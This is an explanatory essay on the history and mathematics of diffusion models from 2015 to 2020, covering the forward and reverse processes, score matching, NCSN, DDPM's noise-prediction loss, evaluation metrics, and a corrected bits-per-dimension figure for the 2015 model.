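# Why diffusion models lagged from 2015 to 2020: reformulation, architecture and compute

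## What diffusion models are and what the claim about them says

Diffusion models are generative models, programs that learn from a collection of examples, most often images, and produce new examples of the same kind. During training, random noise gradually covers real images until nothing of them remains, and a neural network learns to remove the noise in small steps. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, but its images were poor for five years. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) then reported image-quality scores level with those of the best rival methods. By 2022 the public was using text-to-image systems built on diffusion.

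A popular explanation for why diffusion models lagged from 2015 to 2020 is that the method was missing an idea, and that computing power had little to do with it.

### From photograph to static and back

A generative model approximates the unknown probability distribution that its training examples are assumed to come from. A colour image 32 pixels on a side is a list of 3,072 numbers. Almost every such list looks like static, so the model has to concentrate its probability on the tiny fraction that look like a cat or a lorry. A network can easily assign a positive number to any image. But because probabilities must add up to one, turning that number into a probability means dividing it by the total over all possible images, which nobody can compute for data of this size. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the main families of generative model as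 different ways around this problem.

Diffusion gets around it by splitting the problem into small steps. Suppose the image is a 32-by-32-pixel photograph of a red lorry, with each colour value rescaled to between −1 and 1. The forward process, which turns data into noise, needs no neural network. Each step shrinks every value slightly toward zero and adds a small random number drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian). Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, adding more noise at each one. On their schedule, simple arithmetic gives the proportion of image and noise at any step. After 100 steps, each value keeps about 95% of its original size, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, and the lorry is grainy but easy to recognise. By step 500, only 28% of each value remains, against noise of 0.96, so perhaps a reddish patch survives. At step 1,000, less than 1% remains and the image is effectively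 static.

The reverse process, which turns noise into data, is the learned part. In the 2020 version, the network receives a noisy image and the step number, and estimates the noise in the image. Training examples take very little computation to make, because the noise of many steps can be merged into a single draw. *What are Diffusion Models?* by Weng derives this shortcut line by line. The training program takes a real photograph, picks a step at random and adds all the noise up to that step at once. It then penalises the squared difference between the network's estimate and the added noise. To generate a new image, the sampling program starts from fresh random static, so each run gives a different picture. It then runs the network, subtracts a small part of the estimated noise and adds back a little new noise, repeating this 1,000 times. The broad layout appears first (a dark road, a reddish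 block), and the wheels and windows appear later.

Diffusion models remove noise in many small steps because one large step would produce a blur. Many photographs could produce the same heavily noised image, and a network that minimises squared error will predict something like their average. Over a small step, the range of possibilities is much narrower. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues relied on an older mathematical result that if each forward step adds little enough Gaussian noise, the matching reverse step is also close to Gaussian, so the network only has to predict a mean and a variance. In *Perspectives on diffusion*, Dieleman still finds it rather surprising that this approximation works, since errors can accumulate over the whole chain.

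### The rival families

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image in a single pass, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. GANs can produce very realistic images, but their training is unstable, and the generator may end up making only a few kinds of image.

An autoregressive model generates an image one value at a time, each conditioned on all the values before it. It gives exact probabilities, which are usually very good, but it generates images slowly and in a fixed order.

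A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image from a code. Both train on a variational bound, which is a computable lower limit on the log probability that the model gives the data. VAE images tend to be blurry because the decoder averages over different images whose codes overlap.

A flow turns noise into an image through a chain of invertible functions, so the exact probability of any image can be computed. But invertibility restricts the network's design, and flows have been hard to scale to large images.

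Diffusion models are closest to VAEs. Lai and colleagues describe the 2020 version as a deep VAE with a fixed noising process in place of the learned encoder, and both are trained on a variational bound. A diffusion model needs neither the opposing network used to train a GAN nor the invertible network a flow requires.

### How researchers score a generative model

Three measures of quality and one of cost recur in the literature on diffusion.

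To compute the Inception score, researchers run generated images through Inception, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. The score is high when the classifier places each image firmly in a few classes and the classes vary across images. It therefore rewards recognisable objects and some variety. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, note that the score agrees with human judgement but does not use real images. A model that produced one perfect picture per class could score very well.

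Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to fix this problem. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images in the classifier's features, and a lower score means the generated set as a whole is closer to the real one. They tested it by damaging images with increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and the FID rose with the damage. The score still depends on which real images are used for comparison. Ho and colleagues' best-known figure, 3.17, uses the training images, as was customary. Against held-out test images, the same model scores 5.24.

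Bits per dimension instead measures the quality of the model's probabilities. It is the average number of bits needed to store one colour value of one pixel when images are compressed without loss, using a code built on those probabilities. Lower is better, and an uncompressed value takes 8. A model scores well if it gives every real image a reasonable probability and predicts every detail, visible or not. Including invisible details matters for diffusion because Ho and colleagues found that most of the bits in their models' codes described details that no viewer would notice.

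Compute is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of a training run. A FLOP count shows how much computation went into a result, but the result itself has to be assessed with one of the other measures.

*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows why a model can do well on one measure of quality and badly on another. If 1% of samples come from a model that assigns high probability to real images and 99% come from a white-noise generator, nearly all the samples are useless, yet the log probability of a real image falls by at most log 100. That is about 6.6 bits for the whole image, or roughly 0.002 bits per dimension for a 32-by-32 colour picture. Conversely, a lookup table of training photographs produces flawless images but assigns almost no probability to a new one.

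Actual models show the same disagreement. Ho and colleagues collected the following results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, for models that receive no class labels. DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) is their own model, and NCSN (noise conditional score network) is a closely related model from 2019.

| Model | Family | Inception score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
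|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | autoregressive | 4.60 | 65.93 | 3.03 |
| SNGAN | GAN | 8.22 | 21.7 | – |
| NCSN | score-based | 8.87 | 25.32 | – |
| StyleGAN2 + ADA | GAN | 9.74 | 3.26 | – |
| DDPM | diffusion | 9.46 | 3.17 | at most 3.75 |

Whether a model is competitive depends on the measure. Gated PixelCNN beats DDPM on bits per dimension, but its FID is about twenty times worse. NCSN is ahead of SNGAN on the Inception score and behind it on FID. In the near-tie at the top, DDPM is slightly ahead on FID and slightly behind on the Inception score. GANs have no entry for bits per dimension because they define no explicit probabilities. Ho and colleagues say that DDPM's probabilities were not competitive with those of other models that provide them, so its success in 2020 was in image quality.

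### The course of events

- 2015: Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues publish the diffusion method.
- 2019: Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, present NCSN.
- June 2020: Ho and colleagues release DDPM.
- Late 2020: Yang Song and colleagues recast both approaches as stochastic differential equations, with noise added in continuous time.
- 2021: Researchers introduce guidance, which steers the reverse process toward a class or a text prompt.
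- 2022: Text-to-image systems built on diffusion, among them DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, reach the public.

In 2019, Song and Ermon trained a network to estimate the score at many levels of noise, rather than starting from the variational bound. The score is the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the data, and it points toward more probable data. Dieleman regards the resulting model as essentially equivalent to a DDPM, although the derivation is completely different. The model had the best Inception score on CIFAR-10 among models without class labels, and its FID was respectable but much worse than what was achieved a year later. The lag was therefore five years for the line of work that began with the 2015 paper, but nearer four for the broader idea of generating images by removing noise at many levels.

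### The claim in four parts

The popular reading combines four statements, and evidence can support some of them without supporting the rest.

1. The method was essentially complete in 2015. A comparison of the 2015 and 2020 equations can test this. "Essentially" carries much of the weight, since the claim also needs something to have been missing, and that something must be small on paper and large in its effect.
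2. The method was uncompetitive until 2020. Ho and colleagues support this when they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown diffusion models producing high-quality samples. But FID dates from 2017, so the 2015 paper could not report it, and any verdict on the original model has to rest on other measures or on the look of its images.
3. What changed was conceptual. The best test is an experiment that changes the idea and leaves the network and the training budget alone.
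4. Compute was not what held the method back. This turns on what the 2020 result cost, and on whether researchers could have paid that cost several years earlier.

AI systems that do AI research could multiply the supply of ideas much faster than anyone can build chips. If only a missing idea held back diffusion models, they give forecasters an example of progress that such systems could bring about sooner without more compute. If diffusion models also needed cheaper experiments, they are evidence against that kind of speedup.

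The last two statements are separate claims, because what compute did not cause need not have come from ideas. There are at least three candidate causes, namely reformulation, architecture and compute. Reformulation means changing the objective, the predicted quantity or the sampling rule without needing a larger network or more compute. One example is training the network to predict the added noise instead of the mean of the next reverse step, as an earlier version did. This changes neither the size of the network nor the compute per training step. Architecture means the design of the network. For images, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used a multi-scale convolutional network. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image, enlarges it again and links layers of equal size. They added self-attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence one another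 directly. Song and Ermon, whose network also drew on the U-Net, remark that architecture plays an important role in sample quality.

In the narrow sense, compute is the FLOP count of a single final training run. In the wide sense, called experiment compute, it is all the compute used to find the method, including failed runs and tuning. A method may take little compute to train once somebody knows the recipe, even if finding it took a lot.

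The formulation, the architecture and the available compute could all have changed between 2015 and 2020, so comparing the first model with the later one cannot show which of them mattered. They also aren't fully independent, because a new architecture may be practical only on newer hardware, and more compute for experiments makes it easier to find a good reformulation. Even if the final training run would have been affordable in 2015, the architecture or the compute needed for experiments could still explain the delay.

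## The 2015 method and how well it worked

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wanted a general-purpose probability model, and they tested theirs on other data as well as images. As they saw it, researchers had to choose between simple distributions, which fit rich data badly, and flexible ones, whose normalising constant takes too much computation. They wanted a flexible model that still allowed exact sampling and quick evaluation of probabilities. They borrowed from statistical physics the idea of gradually adding noise to data and then reversing the process.

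### The noising step and its reversal

Write an image as a list of numbers x₀, rescaled so that the values have variance 1 across the data set, and let xₜ be the same image after t steps of noise. Each forward step draws xₜ from a Gaussian:

q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N( xₜ ; √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ , βₜ I )

N(x; m, V) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance V. The I means that every colour value receives independent noise, and the diffusion rate βₜ sets how much. Because of the square root, values with variance 1 before the step still have variance (1 − βₜ) + βₜ = 1 after it. After enough steps T, the images follow a standard Gaussian, from which the reverse process starts.

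The model assumes that each reverse step is Gaussian too:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = N( xₜ₋₁ ; f_μ(xₜ, t) , f_Σ(xₜ, t) )

The learned functions, f_μ and f_Σ, take the noisier image and output the mean and variance of the slightly cleaner one.

A 1949 result by the mathematician William Feller justifies this for small steps. Bayes' rule shows roughly why it holds. The probability of an earlier image, given the later one, is proportional to the forward kernel times the density of all images at step t − 1. As a function of the earlier image, the kernel is a bump of width √βₜ. If the bump is narrow enough, the logarithm of the density is almost a straight line across it. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a straight line is another Gaussian of the same width with a shifted centre.

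This argument fails when the steps are large. Suppose one pixel is either black or white in nearly every training image. If a single step adds so much noise that the pixel comes out mid-grey, it could have been either, so the distribution of its earlier value has two peaks, and a Gaussian has only one. If the step moves the pixel by only a few hundredths, its earlier value must be close to its present one, and a single peak describes the distribution well.

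### The training objective

The probability the model gives an image is a sum over every chain of noisy images that could end in it, and there are far too many chains to add up. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues borrowed a method from physics and averaged over forward runs instead. They start from the real image, add noise step by step, and divide the probability of the resulting path under the learned reverse process by its probability under the forward process. The average of this ratio is exactly the probability the model gives the image. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so averaging the log ratios gives a lower limit on the log probability. Training maximises this limit, called the variational bound K.

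After some rearranging with Bayes' rule, the bound becomes

K = − Σ E[ KL( q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀) ‖ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) ) ] + entropy terms

where the sum runs from t = 2 to T, and E is the average over training images and noise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / p(x) ] dx

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, it is the average number of extra bits used by a code designed for p when the data come from q.

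Each KL term compares two distributions for the same reverse step. The first, q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀), is conditioned on the original image as well as the noisy one, and is exactly Gaussian for steps of any size. The second is the network's estimate, which is based on the noisy image alone. If both are Gaussian with variance σ², the KL divergence between them is the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². For example, if the network's mean for one colour value is off by 0.05 and the variance is 0.01, the divergence is 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out that this turns an intractable problem in probability into a regression problem.

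The remaining terms are entropies, which depend only on the amount of noise at each step. The sum starts at 2 because the last reverse step has no learned part. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues made that step a copy of the first forward step to avoid an edge effect, so a finished sample still contains a little noise.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also learned the noise schedule. For Gaussian diffusion, they trained β₂ to β_T along with the network's weights by gradient ascent on K, holding the random draws fixed when computing the derivatives. They kept β₁ at a small constant to prevent overfitting. A footnote in the corrected version of the paper reports that a fixed schedule, βₜ = 1/(T − t + 1), did just as well in recent experiments. They had already used this schedule for a variant of the method that works on binary data. With 1,000 steps, it leaves a colour value at 71% of its original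 size halfway through the chain, compared with 28% on the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

The learned variance probably mattered little as well. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the entropy of each reverse step that depend only on the forward process. On the fixed schedule, these bounds correspond to variances of βₜ and βₜ(t − 1)/t. At step 2 the lower variance is half the upper one, but by step 500 they differ by 0.2%. So over most of the chain, the network had little to learn about the variance, and nearly all the difficulty was in learning the mean.

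### The network

The image models used a convolutional network built from layers that the paper calls multi-scale convolution. Each layer makes several smaller copies of its input by averaging neighbouring pixels (mean pooling), applies a convolution at every size, including the original, then enlarges the results to full resolution and adds them up. The small copies let the network relate distant parts of an image, while the full-size copy preserves detail. The network applies several of these layers, then dense layers that process each pixel separately. For CIFAR-10, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues added a parallel pathway of fully connected layers, which process the whole image at once. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used only the fully connected pathway.

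The network uses the step number only at the end. For each pixel, it produces one set of coefficients for the mean and another for the variance. A readout stage multiplies these coefficients by the values of "bump" functions at the current step and adds up the results. The bump functions are smooth humps centred on different points of the chain, so at step 300, for example, the coefficients whose humps lie near 300 dominate. One network can therefore handle every step in the chain, but its main layers process the image without direct information about the image's noise level.

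The readout also doesn't produce the mean directly. It produces a target value z for each pixel, and the mean of the reverse step is

μ = (1 − Σ) · x + Σ · z

where x is the pixel's present value and Σ is the predicted variance. With a variance of 0.01, the pixel moves 1% of the way toward its target. If the network's raw output for the variance is zero, Σ equals βₜ, so the network learns corrections to the forward process and does not have to learn each reverse step from nothing.

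All the image models used 1,000 steps except the one for photographs of bark, which used 500. For most data sets, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained with SFO, an optimiser that Sohl-Dickstein had helped to develop. For CIFAR-10 they used the more common RMSprop. They released their code, but the paper gives neither the hardware nor the training time, so the FLOPs used in the original runs can't be calculated directly from it.

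### Results on digits, leaves and bark

The method worked almost perfectly on toy data. One test used binary sequences of length 20 with a 1 in every fifth place. There are five such sequences, so a perfect model would assign each a log probability of −2.322 bits. The diffusion model's bound was −2.414 bits.

On MNIST, the diffusion model scored 317 bits, compared with 325 for a GAN, then a year-old method, and 309 for the earlier deep generative stochastic network. Diffusion came close to its best rival, but these scores are Parzen-window estimates, which are a poor guide to model quality. Each estimate is computed by drawing samples from the model (usually 10,000), placing a small Gaussian on each, and measuring the density this mixture gives the test images.

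Theis and colleagues showed how misleading this test can be. They clustered the MNIST images and built a model that reproduces one of 10,000 cluster centres. It scored 313 nats (the natural-logarithm unit, equal to 1.44 bits), or about 452 bits, while real training images scored 243 nats, or about 351 bits. Because the cluster centres outscored real images, the test can't settle whether 317 bits is a worse result than 325.

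The result on dead leaves is firmer. These artificial images of overlapping discs of many sizes share some of the statistics of natural scenes. The diffusion model reached a bound of 1.489 bits per pixel, against 1.244 for the previous best model on identical training and test data. These figures are log densities, so higher is better. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues observe that the samples had fairly consistent overlaps and circle-like objects, especially at small sizes.

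The diffusion model lost its lead within the year. *Generative Image Modeling Using Spatial LSTMs* (Theis and Bethge, 2015) introduced RIDE, an autoregressive model built on a recurrent network. The largest version of RIDE matched the diffusion model's score of 1.489, and averaging its predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of the image raised its score to 1.501.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced a 100-by-100-pixel square in the bark photographs with noise and had the model fill it in, using a formula for steering samples similar to those in later work on guidance. A crack at the edge of the square continued plausibly into the filled area. They also showed CIFAR-10 samples but reported no measure of their quality.

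### What 5.4 bits per pixel means

For CIFAR-10, the paper reports K = 5.4 ± 0.2 bits per pixel, correcting the 11.895 that Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had given in the conference proceedings. The corrected figure has caused confusion ever since.

The first figure was too high because stored colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A model of continuous values can place a narrow spike of density, of unlimited height, on each whole number, so the log density can grow without the model learning anything about pictures. The standard remedy is to add uniform random noise, one unit wide, to every value before training. Theis and colleagues prove that the log density of the noisy data is, on average, a lower bound on the log probability of the original whole numbers. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues applied this remedy, and their figure fell by more than half.

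The corrected 5.4 is still a log density for data with variance 1, so higher is better. Bits per dimension, where lower is better, is measured per colour value on the 0 to 255 scale. Converting between them takes two steps.

The first is to divide by the number of colour channels. The paper's table confirms that a CIFAR-10 "pixel" includes all three. It lists K as 5.4 bits and the improvement over a plain Gaussian as 11.5 bits, so the plain Gaussian scores 5.4 − 11.5 = −6.1 bits. That is three times −2.05, the Gaussian's score for a single value of variance 1. The same subtraction gives −2.05 for the dead-leaves images, which have one channel. Each CIFAR-10 colour value therefore has a log density of 5.4 / 3 = 1.8 bits.

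The second step undoes the rescaling. CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 63 on the original scale. Returning the data to that scale spreads the same probability over a range 63 times as wide, which lowers the log density by log₂ 63, or about 6.0 bits per dimension. The log density is then 1.8 − 6.0 = −4.2, so a code built on the model needs about 4.2 bits per dimension.

The CIFAR-10 table in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord and colleagues, 2016) is consistent with this, listing the 2015 model as "Deep Diffusion" at 4.20 bits per dimension. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (van den Oord and colleagues, 2016) repeats the figure.

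Other papers seem to have copied the 2015 log density without converting it. *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (Kingma and colleagues, 2016) and *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) both give 5.40 in a column of bits per dimension, and Ho and colleagues (2020) list the original diffusion model at "≤ 5.40". These entries can't be right, because 5.40 bits per dimension would require colour values with a standard deviation of about 147, and values between 0 and 255 cannot have one above 127.5.

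The error makes the original model look much worse than it was. A single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the images scores 4.70 bits per dimension, which is better than the incorrect 5.40 but half a bit worse than the correct 4.20. The error also inflates the progress made by 2020. DDPM scored at most 3.75, so the gain was 0.45 bits per dimension rather than 1.65.

Even part of the 0.45 may come from how the models handle whole-number pixel values. DDPM assigns probabilities to them directly, while the 2015 model relied on added noise. Salimans and colleagues trained one autoregressive model both ways and got 2.92 bits per dimension with direct probabilities and 3.11 with added noise. That 0.19 difference may not carry over to diffusion, but it is large compared with 0.45.

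### The likelihood models of 2015 and 2016

Once the units are corrected, the diffusion model ranks in the middle of the models from its year. The table lists CIFAR-10 results collected by later papers and uses the converted value for the diffusion model.

| Model | Year | Type | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate Gaussian | – | baseline | 4.70 |
| NICE | 2014 | flow | 4.48 |
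| **Diffusion** | 2015 | diffusion | 4.20 |
| DRAW | 2015 | VAE | 4.13 |
| Deep GMMs | 2014 | mixture of Gaussians | 4.00 |
| Convolutional DRAW | 2016 | VAE | 3.58 |
| Real NVP | 2016 | flow | 3.49 |
| RIDE | 2015 | autoregressive | 3.47 |
| PixelCNN | 2016 | autoregressive | 3.14 |
| ResNet VAE with IAF | 2016 | VAE | 3.11 |
| Gated PixelCNN | 2016 | autoregressive | 3.03 |
| PixelRNN | 2016 | autoregressive | 3.00 |

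Small differences in the table mean little. The diffusion and VAE entries are upper bounds, so the true values may be lower. Theis and Bethge also note that DRAW treated colour values as probabilities, which makes it hard to compare with other image models. Still, the diffusion model did better than the best-known flow of the time and was within 0.2 bits of two other methods. Of the 2015 models, only RIDE was far ahead of it.

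A year later, the best flow had improved by about one bit per dimension, from 4.48 to 3.49, and so had the best VAE, from 4.13 to 3.11. The best autoregressive models had reached 3.0. The tables contain no newer diffusion model, so diffusion fell behind because the other families improved.

Better networks account for some of that improvement. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, going from one recurrent layer to twelve lowered the validation score from 3.30 to 3.06 with the training objective unchanged. In a separate comparison of twelve-layer networks, adding residual and skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers, lowered the score from 3.22 to 3.06. For the larger ImageNet collection, van den Oord and colleagues reported in 2016 that computation time and GPU memory were the main limits on the size of their models. Their models belong to a rival family, so this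 doesn't show that diffusion would have gained as much from a larger network.

Diffusion was therefore competitive in early 2015 when judged by the probabilities it assigns to data, the measure Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues designed it for. It fell behind on that measure within about a year and had not caught up by 2020, when the best bound Ho and colleagues reported for DDPM was 3.70, worse than the 3.58 that convolutional DRAW reached in 2016.

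### What was present in 2015 and what was absent

The 2015 paper already contained most of the framework that Ho and colleagues used, including the Gaussian forward process, Gaussian reverse steps and a bound made of KL terms with exact formulas. It used one network for all the steps, and the footnote on schedules removed the need to learn the noise levels. Ho and colleagues also kept the chain length, choosing 1,000 steps so that sampling would take as many network runs as in earlier work.

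The 2015 objective trained the network to move each pixel toward a target value. Nobody had yet trained a diffusion model to predict the added noise. The objective was also the full bound, including the weights on each step, which Ho and colleagues later dropped.

The network changed at least as visibly. The 2015 design had no U-Net, self-attention or residual connections, and it used the step number only in its readout. Ho and colleagues supplied the step number as an embedding and described their U-Net as similar to PixelCNN++. Some of these parts were hardly available in early 2015. The U-Net appeared that year as a way to mark regions in images, and the paper that popularised residual networks came out in December. Salimans and colleagues brought a similar layout into autoregressive image modelling with PixelCNN++. When they removed the shortcut connections between its early and late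 layers, the model failed to train.

Ho and colleagues report no Inception score or FID for the original model, so the improvement in image quality between 2015 and 2020, which made diffusion famous, has no measured baseline.

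## What changed in the mathematics between 2015 and 2020

DDPM's training objective comes from two sources, the 2015 bound and a line of work on the score that began in 2005 and led to NCSN in 2019. Ho and colleagues connected the two, and the loss they trained on is easier to understand in terms of the score.

### Learning a gradient instead of a density

If a network assigns each image x a positive number f(x), the probability density of x is f(x)/Z, where Z is the total of f over all images, which cannot be computed. The logarithm of this density is log f(x) − log Z. Since Z is the same for every image, log Z drops out of the gradient with respect to x. A network that outputs this gradient, called the score and written s(x), therefore does not require Z.

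Training such a network seems to need the true score of the data, which is unknown. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, found a way around this. He started from the average squared distance between the two scores:

J = ½ E ‖ s(x) − ∇ log p_data(x) ‖²

Expanding the square leaves one awkward term, the average of s(x) times the data's score. In one dimension this is ∫ p · s · (log p)′ dx. But p · (log p)′ is just p′, and integration by parts turns ∫ s · p′ dx into −∫ s′ · p dx, provided that p · s shrinks to zero far from the data. The unknown score has gone, and the objective becomes

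J = E [ Σᵢ ( ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ + ½ sᵢ² ) ] + constant

This is an average over training examples of quantities computed from the network. The formula can be checked on a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1/m. Its score is −m(x − μ), so J is −m plus ½m² times the average squared distance from μ. J is smallest when μ is the sample mean and 1/m is the sample variance, which are also the maximum likelihood estimates.

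Hyvärinen tried the method on four-dimensional synthetic data and on image patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The derivative term takes a lot of computation on larger problems, because it needs one derivative for each colour value, or 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour image. Song and Ermon judge that this version does not scale to deep networks and high-dimensional data.

### Denoising estimates the score

In a 2010 technical report that he published in 2011, Pascal Vincent connected score matching to denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to recover a clean input from a corrupted copy. His version of the objective, denoising score matching, removed the derivatives.

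Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to an image, giving x̃ = x + σε, where ε is a draw from a standard Gaussian. Given the clean image, the density of x̃ is a Gaussian centred on x, and its score is known exactly:

∇ log q(x̃ | x) = (x − x̃)/σ² = −ε/σ

If a colour value of 0.50 becomes 0.62 under noise with σ = 0.1, the target is −0.12/0.01 = −12. It points back toward the clean value. Training minimises

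½ E ‖ s(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ² ‖²

Vincent proved that the network minimising this loss outputs the score of the noised data distribution, ∇ log q(x̃), even though no training example contains that quantity. The proof again uses the cross term. The density of noised images is an average over clean ones, q(x̃) = ∫ p(x) q(x̃ | x) dx, so its gradient is the same average of the gradients of q(x̃ | x). Multiplying by s(x̃) and integrating gives the cross term, which has the same value whether the target is the score of the whole distribution or the score given one clean image, so the two losses differ only by a constant.

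Averaging over all the possible clean images blurs a one-step reconstruction, but it is useful here because the mean of the targets over those images is exactly the score.

*What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) similarly shows that a wider class of autoencoders estimates the score. Researchers could therefore learn a score with little computation three years before the first diffusion model. But this was the score of the noised data, which matched the score of the clean data only when σ was small.

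### Why one noise level fails

Langevin dynamics, a method from physics, turns a score into samples. It starts anywhere and repeats the update

x ← x + (a/2) · s(x) + √a · z

where a is a small step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The score term moves x uphill toward more probable images, and the noise keeps it from settling on the nearest peak. With tiny steps and enough of them, x becomes an exact sample.

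Song and Ermon showed why score matching fails on images. Real images occupy a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. The density is zero off that surface, so its logarithm has no gradient there. When they trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, using a variant of score matching with random projections, the loss fell at first and then fluctuated irregularly. Adding noise too faint to see, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, made the loss converge.

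Such faint noise leaves two other problems. The first is that a sampler starts from pure noise, far from any photograph, where the network has had no training examples. Song and Ermon illustrated this with two clusters of points in a plane, one holding a fifth of the data and the other four fifths. The learned score was accurate only near the clusters.

In that experiment, Langevin dynamics sampled the clusters in the wrong proportions even with the exact score. Near one isolated cluster, the density is that cluster's own density times its share of the data. The share is a constant factor, so it disappears from the score, just as Z did. A sampler could recover the proportions only by crossing the empty region between the clusters many times, which takes a very large number of steps.

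Strong noise solves both problems. It spreads training examples into the empty regions and merges the clusters into one broad peak, skewed toward the larger cluster. But a network trained only on strong noise learns the distribution of badly degraded images. A single noise level σ therefore gives either a score that is useless far from the data or a score for the wrong distribution. Song and Ermon trained a baseline with σ = 0.01 alone, and it failed to generate reasonable images.

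### How NCSN trains and samples

NCSN uses many noise levels and gives one network both the noisy image and its noise level, σ. Song and Ermon chose ten levels, from 1 down to 0.01, each about 0.6 times the one before.

They then had to decide how much each level should count. The size of the score grows roughly as 1/σ, so it is about a hundred times larger at the faintest noise than at the strongest, and the squared errors differ by a factor of around ten thousand. Song and Ermon multiplied each level's loss by σ² to even this out. Since (x̃ − x)/σ is the standard Gaussian draw ε, the weighted loss at every level is

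½ E ‖ σ · s(x̃, σ) + ε ‖²

The quantity −σ · s estimates the added noise, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate, weighted equally at every noise level. NCSN's 2019 loss was therefore already a noise-prediction loss, although the network still output the score.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from uniform random noise and runs 100 Langevin updates at σ = 1. It then runs 100 updates at each lower noise level, down to σ = 0.01, starting each time from the previous level's result. The ten levels require 1,000 runs of the network in total. This method is called annealed Langevin dynamics, after simulated annealing, an optimisation method that gradually lowers a temperature.

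The step size a at each level is proportional to σ², and with Song and Ermon's settings a/(2σ²) is always 0.1. If the network's noise estimate is right, each update removes 10% of the noise in the image and adds fresh noise with standard deviation 0.45σ. The noise variance hardly changes, going from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.20σ² = 1.01σ². Updates within a level rearrange the image, and the noise falls when the sampler moves to a lower σ.

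At strong noise the sampler can move easily between very different images, so it produces the various broad compositions in roughly the right proportions. The samples from each noise level then serve as starting points for the next, in a region where the network had training examples. On the two-cluster problem, annealed Langevin dynamics with ten noise levels recovered the correct proportions of the two clusters.

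### From the 2015 bound to noise prediction

Ho and colleagues started from the 2015 variational bound. They fixed the noise schedule and the variances of the reverse steps, so the network had to learn only the mean of each step.

Write αₜ = 1 − βₜ for the share of variance that survives step t, and ᾱₜ for the product α₁α₂…αₜ. Two forward steps show how the noise accumulates. The first adds variance β₁, and the second shrinks that to α₂β₁ and adds β₂. The total is α₂(1 − α₁) + (1 − α₂) = 1 − α₁α₂. The same pattern continues down the chain, so a single draw produces the image at any step:

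xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The bound compares the network's reverse step with q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, x₀), the distribution of the slightly cleaner image when the original is known. Multiplying the two Gaussians that lead to and from xₜ₋₁ gives its mean:

μ̃ₜ = [ √ᾱₜ₋₁ · βₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) ] · x₀ + [ √αₜ · (1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) / (1 − ᾱₜ) ] · xₜ

At step 500 of DDPM's schedule, the posterior mean μ̃ₜ is 0.003 times the original image plus 0.994 times the noisy one. A network that outputs μ̃ₜ directly would therefore mostly copy its input.

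Ho and colleagues removed the copying by a substitution. The closed form can be solved for the original image, x₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε)/√ᾱₜ. Putting that into the posterior mean and collecting terms gives

μ̃ₜ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε )

Everything on the right except ε is known at sampling time. In this approach, called noise prediction, the network, now written ε_θ(xₜ, t), therefore only has to estimate the noise, and the formula converts that estimate into a mean.

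Each KL term in the bound is the squared difference of the two means divided by twice the reverse variance σₜ². (From here on σₜ is the standard deviation of the reverse step, as in DDPM, and no longer NCSN's noise level.) The xₜ terms cancel, leaving

Lₜ₋₁ = E [ wₜ · ‖ ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t) ‖² ] + constant, with wₜ = βₜ² / ( 2σₜ² αₜ (1 − ᾱₜ) )

Up to this point the result is still the 2015 bound, apart from the fixed variances. Ho and colleagues then departed from it by setting every weight to 1, which gives the simplified loss:

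L_simple = E [ ‖ ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t) ‖² ]

Here the squared error is also averaged over t, which is drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000. Each training update therefore needs only one draw of x₀, t and ε per example, followed by a gradient descent step on that error.

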